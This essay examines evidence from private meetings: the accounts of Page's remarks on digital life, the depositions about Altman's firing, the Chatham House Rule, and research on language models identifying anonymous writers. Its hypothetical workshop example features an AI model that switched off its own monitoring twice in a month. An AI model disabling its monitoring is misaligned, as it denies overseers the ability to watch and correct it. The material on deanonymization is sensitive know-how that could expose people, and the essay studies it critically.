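Page's opinions also differ between the versions. In Tegmark's, Page argues that digital life is the natural next step in the evolution of the universe, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He worries that fear of AI will delay this future or lead to a military takeover of the technology. In the newspaper's version, he expects that humans will merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence will compete until the best wins. In Isaacson's, he asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people.

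Musk's testimony is the only account in which Page says outright that it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans. Tegmark describes Page as an optimist who thinks Musk's fears are mistaken. The testimony alone is not enough to establish whether Page, a founder of Google, welcomed human extinction, because Musk was his opponent in the argument and, by the time he testified, ran an AI company that competed with Google.

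The insult's meaning changes in a similar way. Tegmark explains it as an objection to treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they are made of silicon instead of carbon. Musk says Page condemned him simply for being "pro-human". The word fits both accounts, which is one reason their agreement on it proves less than it seems to.

#### How many witnesses there are

These four versions are not independent of one another. Musk is the obvious source for the retort that only Isaacson prints, in which he swears that he likes humanity, so Isaacson's version and the testimony probably both come from him. Tegmark could be one of the newspaper's two party guests. The newspaper uses the phrase "digital utopia" and spells the insult "specieist" instead of the usual "speciesist", as he does, but the reporters may have read his book. On this reading, there are two sources, Tegmark and Musk,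 and possibly a third, the newspaper's other guest. None of the four versions cites Page's own memory of the evening.

Tegmark is the better witness of the two. He published before Musk sued over OpenAI, he gives Page's reasons in some detail, and he describes both men warmly. He was not neutral, since he shared Musk's concern and Musk had promised to fund research through Tegmark's institute. But if he had wanted to make Page look bad, he would probably have given him a weaker argument.

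By 2026 the story had circulated for years. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called it "oft-told". Katie Baker of The Ringer thought Musk told it so confusingly in court that she might not have followed him without already knowing the story. The jurors may have had more trouble than the journalists, who could fill the gaps from earlier versions.

Retelling has also added mistakes. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal essay, attributes the conversation to *Life 3.0* but dates it to 2017, the year the book was published. It also says Page wants to "let the best minds win", an idea that appears in the newspaper's version but not in Tegmark's. Someone who read only the summary would think one eyewitness had reported all of it.

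Musk's latest version can be checked without relying on journalists' notes, because a court reporter was making a word-for-word transcript. According to Courthouse News, the court reporter asked Musk to repeat an unclear phrase about space travel. The transcript can show whether he said the argument took place at Page's house, but not where it actually took place.

### The removal of Sam Altman

The OpenAI board's decision to remove Altman left far more evidence. A non-profit with a mission to develop AI to benefit humanity controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. The board fired Altman on a video call on 17 November 2023. Within a week he had returned and most of the directors who had voted against him had left, as W. W. Norton recounts.

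Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its non-profit mission. Altman's firing was not the main issue, but a magistrate judge ruled it relevant, so lawyers could ask about it. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). They included parts of the depositions of Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In a deposition, lawyers for each side question a witness under oath before trial.

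Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, had voted to fire Altman. He gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, and a reader posted the available pages as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The deposition is an unusually direct test of a reconstruction because OpenAI's lawyer read him sentences from an article Hagey had adapted from *The Optimist* and asked whether they were true.

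| Claim | Where it appeared | What Sutskever said under oath | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had been waiting until the board's make-up allowed Altman's removal | Hagey's article, March 2025 | "Yes" | Confirmed |
| He had expected OpenAI's staff to cheer | Hagey's article | He expected no strong feelings either way | Corrected |
| The board believed that Altman had a pattern of deception | Hagey, in an interview with Keen On America | He told the independent directors so, and they were concerned | Belief supported; truth of the accusation open |
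| The board approached the rival company Anthropic about a merger | News reports, November 2023 | Merger talks took place, but he did not know who had approached whom | Talks confirmed; who began them open |

#### Sutskever's plans and expectations

Sutskever confirmed the first claim. He said he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became possible after several directors left. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible for most of that time. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever similarly testified at the trial that he had thought about his concerns for about a year.

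Hagey got this right, although Sutskever testified that he had not talked to her for the article and did not know who had. She must have relied on other people or on documents, though readers often assume that an author who describes what a person was thinking heard it from that person.

The same method may explain the mistake about cheering. A colleague who saw that the staff's anger surprised Sutskever might reasonably have inferred that he expected the opposite. Sutskever's correction is probably right, since he knows best what he expected, but he gave it almost two years later. By then it was well known that nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and few people would like to admit they had expected applause. Hagey also wrote that Sutskever was "astounded". The lawyer read both sentences aloud before asking her question, and Sutskever answered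 only the part about cheering.

#### The memo behind the accusation

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors. It begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Sutskever testified that he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

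The memo is better evidence of what Sutskever told the directors than any later recollection, because he wrote it before they acted. It is much weaker evidence that the accusations were true. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost his earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. When asked why he had not spoken to several other people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

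One section, on safety procedures, accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of sending a model to the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about this. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had believed he knew at the time, "through secondhand knowledge", and had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

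Murati gave evidence by video. Bloomberg Government reports that she said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Her testimony supports the memo, but the two are not independent evidence of the same incidents, because she was the source for much of the memo. An author who quotes the memo accurately may still be repeating an account that reached the directors at third hand.

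The memo also complicates early explanations of the firing. Metz and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that the directors no longer trusted Altman to build AI that would benefit humanity. Most of the memo passages that lawyers raised with Sutskever concern honesty and management, not the dangers of AI. Both explanations can be true, since directors responsible for a dangerous technology have good reason to care whether their chief executive tells the truth. But nothing in those passages confirms speculation at the time that the board had discovered an alarming new capability.

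#### The talks with Anthropic

In November 2023 news agencies reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger and offered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the top job at OpenAI. Sutskever remembered Toner telling the other directors that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended quickly.

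Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. This matters because a board looking for a new chief executive in a crisis is very different from a competitor trying to take control of OpenAI. Toner or Amodei would be a better source on who made first contact. Sutskever opposed the merger. He said that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the most supportive, but he could not definitely remember whether anyone had argued for it.

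### How the case ended

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had said that the case partly depended on whether a jury believed the witnesses, but the jury never had to decide who was right about OpenAI's mission.

After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure, Fortune (2026) noted. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI to do so or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a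 "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS (2026) reported.

The lawsuit is useful to historians mainly because it forced people to hand over documents and answer questions they would otherwise have avoided. The material included emails, diary entries and depositions, according to The Ringer. OpenAI won, but its victory does not show that the memo about Altman was false or that Musk was wrong about Page. The judge also admitted evidence about the firing, but that decision does not establish that the evidence is true.

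### The limits of court records

Lawyers collect evidence to win a case, so they look for what helps their client. Two lawyers questioned Sutskever on the same day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about the accusation of lying and Sutskever's wish to see Altman dismissed. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked how much of the memo Sutskever had checked and about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic. Someone who read only Molo's questions would find a chief scientist's damning verdict on Altman, while someone who read only Eddy's would think an inexperienced board had acted on gossip.

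Even the exhibits can influence a witness. Eddy complained that Molo had given Sutskever documents with passages already highlighted, and stated for the record that the originals had no highlighting. Molo agreed. Quotations from exhibits in a transcript may also be slightly wrong, because they record what a lawyer read aloud. In this transcript, the title of Hagey's article begins "The Secrets of Misdirection", but the Journal printed "The Secrets and Misdirection".

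The two sides also fought over what to disclose. Sutskever had written another memo criticising Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. Molo said they should have produced it, while Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that nobody had asked for it. She also told Sutskever not to reveal how much his stake in OpenAI was worth. At one point the lawyers talked over each other so much that the court reporter stopped taking the record and called a five-minute break.

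Sutskever had some reason to protect OpenAI. He still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His confirmation that he had accused its chief executive of lying is more convincing because it went against that interest. His account of Toner and Anthropic deserves more caution because it helped OpenAI by making its former directors and a competitor look bad. He may have been honest about both.

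Witnesses under oath have a strong reason not to lie, but they can still forget or misremember. Sutskever repeatedly said he could not remember details, including exactly who had left the board before the firing. When Eddy asked how he had obtained screenshots of texts between Brockman and Altman, he answered, "I don't remember." She asked whether they had come from Murati, and he said he thought so. Her question may have reminded him of the truth, or it may have suggested the answer. Musk had a similar difficulty at the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer suggested Musk's account of reading a 2018 document differed from what he had said earlier under oath.

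The clearest example from a closed meeting is a remark by Toner that newspapers had reported in 2023. After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever confirmed that she had said "something to the effect of that", only more directly. Eddy had described the remark before asking Sutskever about it, so he did not have to recall it unaided, but he did correct her by saying that Toner had been speaking to executives, not employees. An author could safely paraphrase the exchange, but would need better evidence to put Toner's reply in quotation marks.

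The public often sees only part of what a witness said. The posted transcript of Sutskever's deposition jumps from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300. Just before the second gap, Molo asked why the board had decided to resign and reinstate Altman, but Sutskever's answer is not on the posted pages.

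## Whether unattributed remarks can be traced, and who answers for them

Most published accounts of closed meetings leave out the speakers' names. Readers may still identify a speaker whom the hosts promised to protect, or a claim may influence policy even though readers have nobody to question about it. Hosts who guard against one of these problems often make the other more likely, because a fuller description of the speaker helps readers both to judge a remark and to guess who made it.

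### How a few details narrow down the speaker

An anonymity set is the group of people who could have made an unattributed remark, given everything published about the speaker. Suppose the hosts of Joan Petrie's workshop publish the names of all 40 guests. Somebody then writes that a speaker there expected his company to release a model that had failed a safety test. Each further detail about the speaker shrinks the set:

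| What readers know about the speaker | Guests who fit | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One of the guests | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| "A researcher at a leading AI company" | 8 | 3 bits |
| "He" | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| He specialises in testing models for dangerous abilities | 2 | 1 bit |

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *n* people are equally likely to be the speaker, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, so every bit readers gain halves the number of possible speakers.

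Mentioning the speaker's employer reduces his anonymity by 2.3 bits, but it lets readers know that he may be aware of his company's plans. The pronoun reduces it by only 0.4 bits but gives readers no useful information, so the writer should leave it out. The specialism reduces it by 1.6 bits and is worth including only if the claim depends on it.

The same pronoun can reveal much more about one guest's identity than about another's. Six of the eight company researchers are men, so "she" would have left two candidates, including Petrie.

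These figures assume that all the remaining candidates are equally likely. If one of the last two has often made the same argument in public, readers may be 90% sure that he is the speaker, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.5 bits. Other guests know more than outsiders. The second man on the shortlist, for example, knows he didn't make the remark, so he knows who did. And if both men work for Halden AI, every reader knows the speaker's affiliation, which the Chatham House Rule also protects.

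Readers can also identify a speaker by combining details from separate accounts. The hosts' report might mention a company researcher, a guest's blog might use "he", and another guest might mention the speaker's specialism on a podcast. If 26 of the 40 guests are men and five share the specialism, each account alone leaves at least five candidates, but together they might leave only two. Privacy researchers use the term *k*-anonymity for a rule that every description must fit at least *k* people. Hosts who want to keep to such a minimum have to agree with their guests on how to describe speakers, because other accounts can add details that the hosts' report leaves out.

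### Attendance lists and consent

The calculation starts at 40 only because the hosts published the guest list. Without it, "a researcher at a leading AI company" might describe 4,000 people worldwide, leaving about 12 bits of uncertainty instead of three.

The Rule forbids revealing who took part, yet some hosts that use it, such as the Bilderberg Meeting, still publish names. Participant lists are also common at private events held under other terms. The French presidential office named AI executives who would attend the G7 summit in June 2026, and their companies confirmed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). The University of Toronto (2026) posted a list of participants for the leaders' working lunch on AI at the summit, but the list is dated four days before the lunch, so it shows whom the hosts expected and doesn't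 confirm who came.

Such lists are useful to the public because they show who had a chance to influence powerful people and which groups the hosts left out. Publishing them conflicts with the Rule unless the people listed consent. The Rule is a promise participants make to one another, so a guest can release the others from keeping his or her attendance secret.

Guests can agree to be listed as attendees without agreeing to have their remarks attributed to them. At its symposium in Luxembourg, the ICRC treated the plenary speakers' attendance as public but kept what they said in discussion under the Rule. It did not circulate the full list outside the session. Hosts should ask guests before the meeting whether they agree to be listed, because a guest who learns about the list afterwards can't take back a remark that has become easier to trace.

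In *On the Chatham House Rule*, Scott Garrabrant proposed keeping attendance secret only for guests who ask. He expected a couple of people at most to ask, and worried that some would not want to single themselves out by doing so. A commenter noted that people who keep attendance secret only when it matters reveal that it matters. Hosts can reduce both problems by asking guests privately and publishing a list that they describe as incomplete. The Curve's website lists about 50 people from its 2024 and 2025 editions, a small fraction of those who came.

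### What language models can identify

Identifying an anonymous writer used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do it cheaply. They measured precision, the share of a model's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of the people it could have identified that it did identify. A model that guesses only when it is confident will usually have higher precision and lower recall.

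Lermen and colleagues collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names and links, they gave summaries of each user's posts to AI agents that could search the web. The agents identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a larger test, models had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000. They achieved a recall of 45% at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. But people who link their accounts are not trying to hide, and the researchers warn that their recall figures may be too high for people trying to stay anonymous.

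Interviews are closer to what people say at a workshop. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of interviews in which an AI tool asked professionals how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Of the 24 that mentioned published work, she linked six to particular publications. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and apparently identified nine people, but two other guesses looked wrong.

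The rate was much lower across the whole collection of 1,250 transcripts, where Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including cases where the search led only to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the interviewees' names for certain, so both counts depend on how well the details fit.

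Li and Anthropic disagreed about what the interviewees had agreed to. The script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that people's answers would not be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Workshop hosts can cause the same misunderstanding when they promise not to attribute remarks. The promise covers what the hosts will print, but a guest may take it to mean that nobody will find out who said what.

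Newer models can sometimes name a writer from one text without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or who wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When the researchers also gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its success on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. A workshop's attendance list would help a model in the same way, with far fewer names to choose from.

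### Why one paraphrased remark is harder to trace

None of these studies tested whether a speaker can be identified from one paraphrased remark. A peer review is usually several paragraphs in the reviewer's own words. A remark in a report by a meeting's hosts may be only 20 words long and written by a drafter, in which case its style is better evidence of who drafted it than of who spoke.

Length makes a large difference. *AuthBench* (2026), a test of software that matches texts by the same author, found this too:

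| Source | Less material | More material |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues: film fans' accounts, at 90% precision | 3.1% matched when the accounts had one film in common | 48.1% matched with ten or more films in common |
| Desai and colleagues: newly published fiction | 14% of authors named from texts under 500 words | 43% named from texts over 4,000 words |
| *AuthBench*: one model's success within its top five guesses | 13.5% for short documents | 54.3% for the longest documents |

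Even a short text can identify its writer if the writer is well known. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. Models from two other companies guessed wrongly. The models also failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale: Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as unknown. A researcher with a popular blog therefore runs a greater risk of being identified than an official who never publishes, especially if the hosts print a whole paragraph in the researcher's own words.

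Paraphrasing does more to disguise a writer's style than to hide distinctive facts. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite a smaller set of private reviews, and two models' success at naming the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. Wen and Li created interviews based on public information about real people, then tested ways of protecting 143 that at least one model had already traced. After they masked names of people, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of the interviews. When they also paraphrased the interviews, the models' average success fell from 62% to 46%. A drafter can reword Petrie's remark completely, but if only one company has had a model switch off its monitoring twice in a month, anyone who knows about the incidents will recognise the company.

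Naming the wrong person can also do harm. When Piper tested a close friend's messages from a private chat group, the model named two other members of the group. Piper thinks that friends pick up one another's habits of speech. Guests at AI risk workshops often share a vocabulary too, so a model could easily name the wrong guest. That guest has no good way to respond, because each denial leaves fewer possible speakers. If everyone except the speaker denies making the remark, their denials identify the speaker.

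An incomplete attendance list makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose events that publish the names of one guest in seven produce 700 unattributed remarks, about 100 of them from people on the lists. If a model attributes 50 of those 100 correctly and five wrongly, its precision for listed speakers is 91%. If it also names somebody for 60 of the other 600 remarks, all 60 answers are wrong because the real speakers are not listed. Only 50 of its 115 answers are then right, and its overall precision is 43%. A model that performs well in a test on listed speakers could therefore name the wrong guest more often than the right one.

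### Claims that nobody answers for

"Experts at a private workshop agreed that companies cannot reliably monitor their own models" sounds like a finding, but readers have nobody to ask about it. A careful writer who wants to cite it should attribute it to whoever published it: "The organisers of a workshop report that 22 of 40 guests agreed, in a show of hands, that..." To check the claim, a reader would need to know:

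- who wrote the sentence, and whether that person was in the room;
- the exact statement that the guests accepted;
- how many agreed, how many disagreed or did not answer, and how the hosts counted;
- who chose the guests, and what kinds of organisation they worked for;
- when they met, and what evidence they had seen.

If the publisher gives none of this, the sentence is evidence only of what the publisher thinks the experts believed. A writer who follows the older wording of the Chatham House Rule can't tell readers which workshop to ask about.

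Leaving out names can also make a contested claim look more authoritative than it is. For example, a lobbyist for Halden AI might tell the workshop that compulsory audits would slow down safety research. The hosts might then write, "Participants warned that compulsory audits could slow down safety research," and Halden could quote this sentence to a parliamentary committee as the view of independent experts. Nobody would have lied or broken the Rule, but the company would be citing its own lobbyist.

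Leaving out a speaker's name can add authority to a claim even when nobody intends it to. For example, when Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations came up at The Future Society's London session, the published account did not identify who had raised it. Removing names mainly helps claims that readers would have doubted if they had known the source. A remark by the leading expert on a subject loses some authority when the name is removed.

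Defenders of anonymity reply that some true statements would never become public without it. Piper, who calls herself slightly fanatical on the subject, argues that societies easily make reasonable things unsayable. She will tolerate a lot of vile anonymous comments to keep hearing the important things that "someone would lose their job for saying". Li's account of the Anthropic interviews shows that people say risky things when they don't expect to be identified. Some scientists criticised their collaborators, and others described uses of AI that their institutions or journals might not allow.

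The reply is convincing for Petrie but not for the lobbyist. Petrie could lose her job, and without anonymity the public would probably never hear about the monitoring failures. The lobbyist could have said the same thing at a press conference. Hosts could therefore ask what a speaker would lose by being named. They could publish damaging facts about a speaker's own employer without naming the speaker, and ask anyone who wants to influence policy to make their recommendation under their own name.

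Readers would still have to be careful, because an unnamed guest can invent a damaging story about a rival with little risk. A regulator who reads Petrie's story should treat it as a reason to investigate. The regulator could ask every large AI company for its records of disabled monitoring without knowing who spoke at the workshop.

### What the remedies cost in confidentiality

Hosts can make their accounts easier to check without naming every speaker:

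| Remedy | What readers gain | What it costs in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | The size of the majority and the minority | Very little, unless nearly everyone gives the same answer |
| Named authors | Somebody to question about the account | The authors may reveal that they attended |
| Dissenting notes | The minority's reasons | Colleagues may recognise a lone dissenter |
| Quotations with consent | Exact words, and sometimes a name | As much as the speaker accepts, though other guests may lose some protection |
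| A sealed record | Eventually, who said what | Nothing at first, unless the record leaks; later, nearly everything |

Publishing vote counts usually carries little risk of exposing anyone, but a unanimous vote reveals how everyone on a published guest list voted. A vote of 39 to one reveals almost as much, since an outsider who guesses that a particular guest voted with the majority has a 97.5% chance of being right. The hosts could write "at least 35 of 40" instead.

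Naming a report's authors probably adds the most accountability for the least risk to confidentiality. An author who attended can tell a journalist whether three people or 30 held a view, and whether a speaker had first-hand knowledge, without identifying anyone. To do this, the author must agree to take questions and have kept good enough notes to answer them. Readers can also compare the account with the author's own published opinions.

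A dissenting note is riskier in a small field, where one unusual argument may be enough to identify a person. The rapporteur should write the note, because several paragraphs in the dissenter's own words would give a language model much more evidence of who wrote them. Dissenters who don't mind being identified can sign their notes.

Garrabrant also suggested setting aside time at the end of a meeting for guests to waive the Rule for their own remarks. One commenter, who had run meetings under the Rule, preferred not to end them with bureaucracy, but the hosts could email everyone the next day to ask for waivers. These waivers can affect people who did not sign them. If five of the eight company researchers let the hosts attribute everything they said, any unattributed remark from a company researcher must have come from one of the other three.

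The hosts would preserve the most information by giving a recording, or notes with names, to an archive that keeps it sealed for a fixed period. Britain releases most cabinet papers this way after about 20 years. Drafters have a good reason to be accurate if they know historians will eventually compare their report with the record. But guests may speak less freely if a recording exists, and a court could order its release early. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Sam Altman as a disappearing email, but lawyers were still questioning him about it two years later.

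The length of the seal is hard to choose. Twenty years would protect most careers but would be far too late to correct a mistaken AI policy. Five years could also be too late, and many guests would still work for the same employers. Hosts could instead let one trusted outsider, such as a retired judge, read the record immediately under the same duty of confidentiality. That person could confirm in a signed statement, for example, that "most participants" meant 22 of 40. One more person would know who said what, but readers would have someone independent of the hosts to question.
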